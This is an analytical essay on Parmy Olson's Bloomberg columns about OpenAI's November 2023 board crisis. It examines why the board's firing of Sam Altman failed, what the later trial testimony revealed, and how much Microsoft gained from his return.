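# Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Columns on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

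## The five days at OpenAI and what Olson wrote about them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, the company had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. In *Altman's Return To OpenAI Is A Strategic Victory For Microsoft*, Parmy Olson (2023), a London-based technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, called the outcome "very, very good" for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. She described a board with a duty to humanity being replaced by one that understood what investors want.

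Olson had been writing about AI since 2016, first at Forbes and then at The Wall Street Journal, according to *Parmy Olson*, her author page at her publisher, Pan Macmillan. Her book *Supremacy* (2024) follows the rivalry between Altman and Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and won the Financial Times business book award. According to the journalist Andrew Hill in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, its thesis is that both men set out to build a world-altering technology, but corporate interests pushed them into making a commercial product. Olson applies much the same idea to a single week in her columns on the board crisis.

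### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This research turned out to need billions of dollars in computing power, and a charity can't raise money by selling shares, so in March 2019 its leaders set up a "capped-profit" company that could take investment and, later, sell products.

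OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn a return if the company succeeded, but only up to a cap that each negotiated in advance. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that went to the charity.

The charity also kept control of the capped-profit subsidiary through its board, which could dismiss the subsidiary's chief executive. Directors of any company have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, and in an ordinary business they owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's directors owed theirs to the mission, as set out in the company's Charter, a short statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and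 the paperwork displayed this prominently in a large purple box at the start. Two further rules limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at one time, and those who held one could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft invested on these terms. It put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, as The Fletcher School recounts, in return for a capped share of future profits and without a seat on the nonprofit board. Microsoft itself maintained in December 2023 that it owned no portion of OpenAI and had only a right to a share of profit distributions, in a statement that Today in the Markets carried. (The arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since October 2025 controlled a public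 benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and Microsoft held roughly 27% of it at the changeover.)

On paper, then, a handful of people with no obligation to investors could remove the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups. The number needed depended on who was still on the board. In 2019 outsiders outnumbered staff by five to three. Three outside directors left during 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Tangermann's *Diversity Fire* lists the six who remained. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University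 research centre.

| Date | Staff on the nonprofit board | Outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Zilis |
| Morning of 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| Evening of 17 November 2023 | Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | None | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |

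OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of the six-member board was four, which the three outsiders reached with Sutskever's vote. Altman and Brockman learned of the decision only after the others had made it. Before Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left earlier in the year, the board had nine members, and the same four people would have been one vote short.

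### From the dismissal to the return

At about noon on the Friday, San Francisco time, Altman joined a video call that Sutskever had convened. He was in a Las Vegas hotel, ahead of the city's Formula One race. Sutskever told him that he was out and that the announcement would follow shortly, and Altman asked whether he could do anything to help. The exchange appears in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, based on more than 300 interviews. Within half an hour, according to CNN, the board had told Brockman that he was losing his seat too and had published its decision. Microsoft's executives had only minutes' notice and no say in the decision, Fortune (2023) reported.

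In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that after a "deliberative review process" the directors had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent one. They also said that a majority of the board was independent. Three of the four directors were independent when the announcement was published, but independent directors had not been a majority that morning. Brockman was to stay on as an employee and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

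By Saturday there were reports that Altman was thinking about a new company, that investors were pressing for his return, and that the board was having second thoughts. On Sunday he was back at OpenAI's offices, wearing a visitor's badge, to negotiate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly mediated. Altman reportedly wanted his old job back and a board seat for Microsoft, with a deadline of five o'clock that afternoon. *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* notes that the reporting at the time left much unclear, including whom Altman was negotiating with and what would happen after the deadline.

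It passed. Murati had meanwhile started trying to rehire Altman, and after one weekend the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Amazon's video-streaming service Twitch. Shear wrote that night that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. His statement was hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the journalist Kara Swisher's sources described a clash between Altman, who wanted to develop AI more aggressively, and directors who wanted more caution.

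A few hours before US stock markets opened on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group inside Microsoft. This seemed to Fortune (2023) to be the end of the story.

OpenAI's staff then published a letter calling on the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign, and threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft if the board refused. More than 500 people had signed by the time Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* was published that Monday. The final count was over 700 of about 770 employees, a figure that 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) repeats from Bloomberg's reporting. The most exact number reported is 745, or 97% of the workforce. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal and the one who had told Altman he was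 fired, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part.

This did not change the board's legal power. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes and could have kept Shear in place for as long as they liked, but they kept negotiating. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. It was already Wednesday in Europe, so DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dates the news a day later than American outlets do. The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

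OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on Wednesday 29 November. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer and that Sutskever left the board, with his future at the company still under discussion. Microsoft received the right to a non-voting board observer. Altman and Taylor published their messages to staff the same day, and Altman wrote in his that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will".

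### What Olson published

Bloomberg Opinion published Olson's main column on the crisis, "Sam Altman's Comeback Is a Strategic Triumph for Microsoft", on or about 22 November, within a day or so of the agreement and a week before the formal reinstatement. The Japan Times reprinted it on 23 November. The Indian business newspaper Mint ran it on 24 November, changing "triumph" to "victory" in the headline and adding its own subheading about Microsoft gaining more control at less risk. Bloomberg's full column requires a subscription, but anyone can read the first two paragraphs of Mint's version.

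Olson begins by comparing Altman, who returned to OpenAI in fewer than five days, with Steve Jobs, who took a decade to return to Apple, and Jack Dorsey, who took seven years to return to Twitter. She describes OpenAI's old board as three staff members and three independent directors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. The old board's fiduciary duty was "to humanity rather than investors". The new board would look much more like that of a typical technology company. Taylor and Summers had sat on many corporate boards and were, she writes, "well-versed in serving the needs of investors like Microsoft".

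OpenAI's own documents support the factual part of this. Her count of the directors is right, and "humanity" is fair shorthand for what the company described as a duty to its Charter. The rest was a forecast that the board would grow to nine seats, with at least one probably going to Microsoft. When she wrote, nobody outside the negotiations knew that Microsoft would get an observer.

A second column by Olson was about the lack of women on the new board. It must have appeared between the announcement of the new directors and 5 December, when the host of a Bloomberg podcast asked her about it. Toner and McCauley, the only two women on the previous board, had both left as part of the deal. Adamczyk and Abrams (2023) raised the same issue in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?*, published in Fortune's newsletter on 27 November. Two days later Taylor promised a "qualified, diverse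 board", and VentureBeat called it ironic that three white men were in charge of finding one.

In the 5 December 2023 episode of the podcast *Crash Course*, Olson discussed the crisis at much greater length than a column allows. The full transcript is public, but software produced it, so it misspells names and identifies Olson only as "Speaker 3". BizNews, a South African business site, republished the transcript with an introductory summary by one of its editors, so the summary's wording is not evidence of Olson's views.

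Olson (2026) revisited the episode on 30 April 2026 in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, a column about the company's finances. She recalls that the nonprofit board fired Altman over complaints about his candour and that he returned "after a staff revolt". She writes that a nonprofit board still controls OpenAI, but its new members are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors, and she sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal. Her one-sentence account of Altman's return mentions the employees but not Microsoft, the victor in the 2023 headline.

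## Why the board could not make the firing stick

On the *Crash Course* podcast, Olson argued that Silicon Valley follows Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, in thinking that directors should give founders free rein. Altman came out of that culture and ran Y Combinator before he ran OpenAI. Many founders also hold enough votes in their companies to remove a director who opposes them.

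Olson wrote that OpenAI was unusual because its board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and used it. She admitted that she had underestimated that power. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a charity has no owners and that one of its directors' main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman therefore had no founder's shares in the charity that he could use to outvote the directors.

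Olson said the directors had little experience of sitting on boards and handled the firing badly. She called putting a nonprofit board in charge of an AI company "not a terrible model", but she also said that the model "just couldn't work".

It is hard to hold both that the firing failed because the directors were inexperienced and that the model couldn't work. If inexperience was the cause, seasoned directors with the same powers could have removed Altman and kept the company going, and the remedy is to appoint better directors. But seasoned directors would also have failed if the model couldn't work. Olson may have meant that the idea was good but failed in practice because of money. That would fit her columns, but the directors' inexperience would then explain much less of the failure.

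Choosing between the two depends partly on whether the directors had good reasons that they failed to present, which few people outside OpenAI knew in December 2023. Without good reasons, the firing might have failed under any board and any structure.

### What the directors had against Altman

Olson suggested, in what she called speculation, that the directors might have fired Altman because they were uneasy about his outside ventures. These included Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs; a device he was planning with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief; and a company that would make AI chips.

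Others shared this view. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article from the Monday of the crisis, conceded that people in Silicon Valley have long run two companies at once, as Steve Jobs did with Apple and Pixar, but added that OpenAI's mission was to develop AI cautiously and that a chip company might speed up AI development. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, thought Altman's travel for his new companies was some evidence that OpenAI was not his absolute priority. She added that nobody yet knew whether this was behind his trouble with the board.

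Former director Helen Toner gave a different explanation in May 2024, in her first long interview about the firing. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Whenever the directors raised a concern, she said, he had an innocent-sounding explanation, so no single incident seemed serious enough to act on. Eventually all four directors who fired him decided that they couldn't believe what he told them.

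Toner's best-known example was that the directors learned on Twitter about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but her account agrees with what Toner had said two years earlier. The episode shows that Altman kept the board poorly informed about OpenAI's most important product, but it doesn't show that he lied.

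Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found more damaging examples for her 2025 book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three of them:

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.
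- Microsoft ran a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved, and the directors did not hear about it from Altman.
- The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, so that OpenAI's investors would not see any of its profits. Altman said that he didn't benefit from it.

The first helps the board's case most, because anyone with access to the committee's decisions could check it. Altman gave the number as three when it was one. The fund comes closest to Olson's guess, since it was a financial interest outside the company proper, but even there the directors' complaint was that they hadn't known about it.

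By November 2023 the directors also had a written file. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" and wrote it up at the board's request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the document ran to 52 pages. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he sent it only to the independent directors. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) reports that much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had passed him screenshots and other documentation.

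### The evidence given under oath

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and most of the people behind the firing testified, in court or in recorded depositions.

Murati's testimony was probably the most important. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she replied "not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to be hard on Altman. But she had campaigned for his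 return in 2023, so she had little to gain from making the directors look right.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described a similar situation to Schizer, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct from a chief executive, even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe. His opinion has limited weight because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his job was to assume that Molo's facts were true and say what followed from them. Still, it explains why an untrue statement about a safety review would matter to this board in particular. The directors had to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, and they couldn't do that if its chief executive misreported which checks a model had passed.

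This also helps reconcile the testimony with what OpenAI's executives told staff in 2023. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote on the Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices, and blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear's statement the next day was consistent with this. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to Field. The directors' main examples are claims that Altman gave people false or incomplete information, sometimes about safety checks, and none is a claim that a particular model was dangerous.

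Toner and Tasha McCauley gave much the same account by video. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises, and said that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. Both women have an interest in defending the decision that cost them their seats. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason not to defend the decision, but he still stood by the substance of his document.

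Altman denied it, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By then Molo could cite seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations and attributed his trouble with the directors to "misunderstandings". He also criticized the way they had removed him and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

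The trial did not settle who was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never reached the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out. If they had, they would have considered whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him, not whether Altman misled his directors. One of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, responded to the verdict with one word, "Appeal", but the wider legal team said it had not yet decided what to do, IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reported.

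Olson's guess about the outside ventures was at best a small part of the explanation. The board's statement on the day of the firing, which said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", was a better guide. The directors had documents and witnesses to support their case, but they gave the public only their conclusion.

### Would a better-run firing have lasted?

On the same podcast, Dave Lee, another Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued that the board had been incompetent. He noted that it accused Altman of a lack of candour but offered no examples. He also thought that one botched firing did not discredit the governance model. Boards of ordinary companies bungle dismissals too, and nobody concludes that shareholders should stop appointing directors.

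Information that has come out since strengthens his first point. On the Sunday, the directors said in a second statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Again they gave no example, although they could have described the three approvals in two sentences. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The directors remained reluctant to explain.

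While the board stayed silent, other people gave their own accounts of the firing. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Nadella told the court that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about, and called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Nadella wanted Altman back, so he is not an impartial judge of the board's skill, but the evidence supports him on this point.

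The board's worst mistake may have been choosing Murati as interim chief executive. The directors were relying on her to hold the company together, and they seem to have assumed that she would defend the decision because she had supplied so much of the evidence for it, but she didn't. According to Toner, Murati told the board that she would not serve unless it could "legitimize" the firing, and never told her own team that her conversations with directors had helped to cause it. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". That may be a fair criticism of Murati, but it reflects worse on the board, which could have asked her before the vote whether she would support the firing in front of the staff.

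The structural explanation is that the directors could decide who held the title of chief executive, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep paying, and OpenAI depended on both. A former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and Altman had been raising more capital to keep it running. Employees had been about to get a chance to sell some of their shares, and Skeet suspected that they were simply more interested in profit than the board was. Experienced directors would have faced the same staff and the same bills. Platformer concluded that even if the board had explained Altman's firing well, it was "never going to win a fight with him".

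Murati and Sutskever offer a partial test, because they knew the reasons better than anyone. Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Yet in the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, and a few hours later she was the first to sign the staff's letter demanding his return. She said in court that she had feared OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had written the 52 pages, signed the same letter and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. They changed sides because they thought the company wouldn't survive without Altman, not because they needed a better explanation of what he had done, and that favours the structural view.

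The threat to leave worked because nearly everyone joined in, yet most of the 700 or so people who signed had heard almost nothing about the board's reasons. If the directors had told staff on the Friday about the safety approvals, the India test and the fund, and Murati had confirmed her part, some of them might have hesitated. Nobody can know how many would have stayed, but a company that loses a third of its staff is in a very different position from one that loses all of them.

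McCauley identified another weakness, unrelated to money. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, but the structure also relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The directors therefore had to judge Altman largely on information that came through him. More experienced directors might have insisted on separate reports from the safety staff or the lawyers, and might have reached a decision sooner, before ChatGPT had made the company so valuable and Altman so famous.

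Skeet thought the board was dysfunctional but still made the right choice. She argued that a nonprofit board has a special duty to see that the organization fulfils its mission, and has cause to act if it believes the chief executive isn't doing so. She wrote this in the week after Altman's return, without knowing what he was supposed to have concealed, so she was defending the directors' right to act more than their evidence. The later testimony supplies the facts her argument lacked. But she also pointed out that the directors had a duty to look after the organization, and that OpenAI could neither research nor deploy anything if most of its staff left or its funding ran out.

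Those two duties conflicted over the weekend. The directors' actions suggest that they did want to save the company, although they had told staff that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, and Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". Reuters reported that after the firing they talked to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. They were looking for a way to keep the organization alive without Altman, but only after they had fired him. Seasoned directors would probably have had a successor and a source of money in place first. Without these, OpenAI's board could keep Altman out only if it was willing to lose the company, and in the end it wasn't.

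## Microsoft's gain from Altman's return

Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into products from Windows to Office, so a board that could put OpenAI's survival at risk in a weekend was a serious danger to Microsoft. Olson argued in her main column that Altman's return removed this danger, because he was coming back to a company with "a clearer corporate direction" and new directors who would look like a "safe pair of hands" to investors and customers. Mint's subheading listed two gains for Microsoft, more control and less risk, and the evidence for less risk is much better.

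### Less risk for Microsoft

On the *Crash Course* podcast, Olson explained the lower risk in terms of liability. As an investor, Microsoft shares in OpenAI's success. If it had hired Altman and his staff into its own laboratory, it would have taken on the legal and reputational risk of whatever they released.

She added that cloud customers find it costly to leave Azure, the service through which Microsoft rents out computing power and storage. A business that switches has to move its data and rebuild some of its software. OpenAI's models attract businesses to Azure, and the cost of leaving keeps them there. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in a 2019 email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped return on the investment. The email was one of more than 200 court documents that the technology news site GeekWire examined.

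Other commentators also named Microsoft the winner that week, but some were describing a different outcome. In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, published on the Monday, the technology analyst Ben Thompson assumed that Altman was about to join Microsoft and called this "a phenomenal outcome" for the company. He wrote that Microsoft had arguably "acquired OpenAI for $0 and zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, short of AGI, but lacked the people who knew how to develop it further, many of whom now seemed likely to follow Altman.

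By Wednesday Altman was going back to OpenAI instead, and *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) also welcomed that result. Commentators who call opposite outcomes a triumph for the same company may simply be admiring whoever looks strongest. But Nadella could also have arranged things so that he would do well either way, in which case it matters which outcome was better for him.

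Dave Lee thought Altman's return was better for Microsoft than hiring OpenAI's staff. His Bloomberg column, which also ran in The Business Standard as *The Winners and Losers in Sam Altman's OpenAI Kingdom*, put Nadella first among the winners because he had protected Microsoft's investment without having to hire around 700 people. Lee believed that hiring them would have taken a great deal of time and money, drawn lawsuits from OpenAI's other backers and annoyed Microsoft's own employees, who had just been through layoffs.

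On the podcast, Lee estimated that hiring the staff would cost roughly $1 billion, when OpenAI was valued at about $86 billion. These figures undercut his argument, because Microsoft would have paid little more than 1% of OpenAI's value for nearly all of its people. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's estimate was about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares OpenAI had promised but not yet given them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged in court an offer of up to $29 billion.

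Even the lower figure comes to more than $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in the company. Thompson's price of $0 was therefore far too low, and Lee's case was stronger than it looked from his own numbers. Nadella said in the deposition that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing", although he preferred it to having them join competitors.

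Olson's point about liability holds up less well. Musk named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit, accusing it of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, and sought up to $134 billion in damages. Microsoft won, but its separation from OpenAI had not protected it from being sued or from scrutiny by competition regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that the British regulator opened an investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. Hiring OpenAI's staff might not have avoided an investigation either, since the regulator later examined Microsoft's hiring of employees from Inflection, another AI company, as a possible merger before clearing it.

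### Who brought Altman back

Olson wondered on the podcast whether Altman could have returned without Nadella's push. Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return, but the court files show that he moved quickly. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, he texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Tuesday morning, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that any OpenAI employee who wanted a job at the company could have one.

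The staff had their own reasons to revolt. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Many also stood to lose money, because their shares would have been worth little if OpenAI collapsed. The pending sale of those shares, which the investment firm Thrive Capital was to lead, valued OpenAI at $86 billion, a figure OODA Loop repeats from the Financial Times.

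DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which one employee said Altman was not the best chief executive but "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". These two anonymous people can't speak for more than 700 employees, but the share sale gave nearly everyone at OpenAI a reason to want the company rescued quickly.

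The same financial interest should have made the threat to leave less believable, since employees who resigned would have given up the shares they were still waiting for. Microsoft was preparing to make up that loss. Helen Toner testified that its offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). She said the offer also changed how the directors thought they could best pursue the mission. Toner may prefer to blame outside pressure for the board's defeat, but she was one of the directors deciding whether to believe the threat.

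Mira Murati's account puts more weight on events inside OpenAI. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026, she repeated the fear she had described in court and said that OpenAI would very likely have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. 凤凰网科技's headline was that the company would have broken up without Altman, a slightly stronger claim than the remarks it quotes. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she said that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement.

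Murati has an obvious interest in describing herself as the rescuer. But Sutskever had the same fear, and told the court that his vote to reinstate Altman was "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Their testimony explains why the directors gave in, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was unimportant, because its job offer helped make a collapse likely.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had better evidence than any columnist because it could read both companies' internal documents. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's staff and executives organized the letter. But the regulator also found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

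Olson was therefore right to raise the question, and Altman most likely needed both Microsoft and the staff. If Microsoft had offered nothing, employees could still have ruined OpenAI by leaving for other companies (Salesforce's chief executive was publicly asking for their CVs). But the directors would have had more reason to wait and see how many really left.

### How much control Microsoft gained

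The best evidence for "more control" is a text conversation on Tuesday 21 November, in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for the board that would supervise him. GeekWire published many of the names after the trial made them public. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, and Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

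This supports Olson's view that the new board would be more comfortable for investors. But Microsoft did not choose the board. Its president, Brad Smith, called Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers still got a seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. The British regulator also found that Microsoft's role in choosing directors was not decisive.

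Olson's forecast of a seat for Microsoft was reasonable when she made it. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella had just promised changes to OpenAI's governance without saying whether he wanted his own directors on the board. But Microsoft got only a non-voting observer, who could attend meetings and see confidential information, Reuters reported in *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023).

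Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board on 9 July 2024. In its letter to OpenAI, Microsoft wrote that the new board had made "significant progress" and that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft likely also wanted to avoid objections from antitrust regulators, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). OpenAI also decided not to have any board observers, although it had reportedly planned to give Apple an observer seat.

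Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit board, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreement omitted it. Microsoft seems to have cared more about avoiding surprises from the board than about having a vote on it, and a vote would have made it harder to tell regulators that it didn't control OpenAI. The board grew to ten members by January 2025, close to Olson's nine, and had eight in May 2026, with no Microsoft executives at either time.

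Olson also said on the podcast that Microsoft "owns" 49% of OpenAI, but the figure refers to a share of profits. Under the January 2023 deal, Microsoft would receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment, up to a fixed cap, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Answer to OpenAI Inquiry* (2023).

Her mistake was easy to make. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website* reported that OpenAI's website called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023, when it changed the wording to "minority economic interest". The cap was also generous. Microsoft's target return was $92 billion on $13 billion invested, and from 2025 the target was to rise by 20% a year, which would have doubled it in about four years. Hood had written of the original 2019 cap that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly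 altruistic".

Most of Microsoft's power came from contracts it had signed before the crisis. In 2019 it supplied 85% of the money from outside partners, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. It was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and had an exclusive licence to its technology, so only Microsoft and OpenAI could sell products based on it.

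The British regulator had to decide whether the crisis had turned this influence into control. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The regulator relied particularly on recent changes that let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere, so its finding is weaker evidence about the months after Altman's return. Still, nothing in the finding suggests that Microsoft gained lasting control in November 2023.

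### Microsoft's stake since 2025

The veto became valuable when OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit structure. Microsoft had to approve the change, which OpenAI needed to complete a large investment from the Japanese company SoftBank. Under the agreement of October 2025, Microsoft received shares worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had put in, with no cap on its returns (Microsoft, 2025). Its 27% stake would have been 32.5% without the dilution from recent funding rounds. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

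The agreement also removed the risk that OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 in any case.

| | November 2023 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Almost half of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of shares, no cap | Still a major shareholder |
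| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products covered to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Cloud services | OpenAI had to use Azure | OpenAI could buy computing elsewhere, with some products tied to Azure | OpenAI can sell all products through any cloud |

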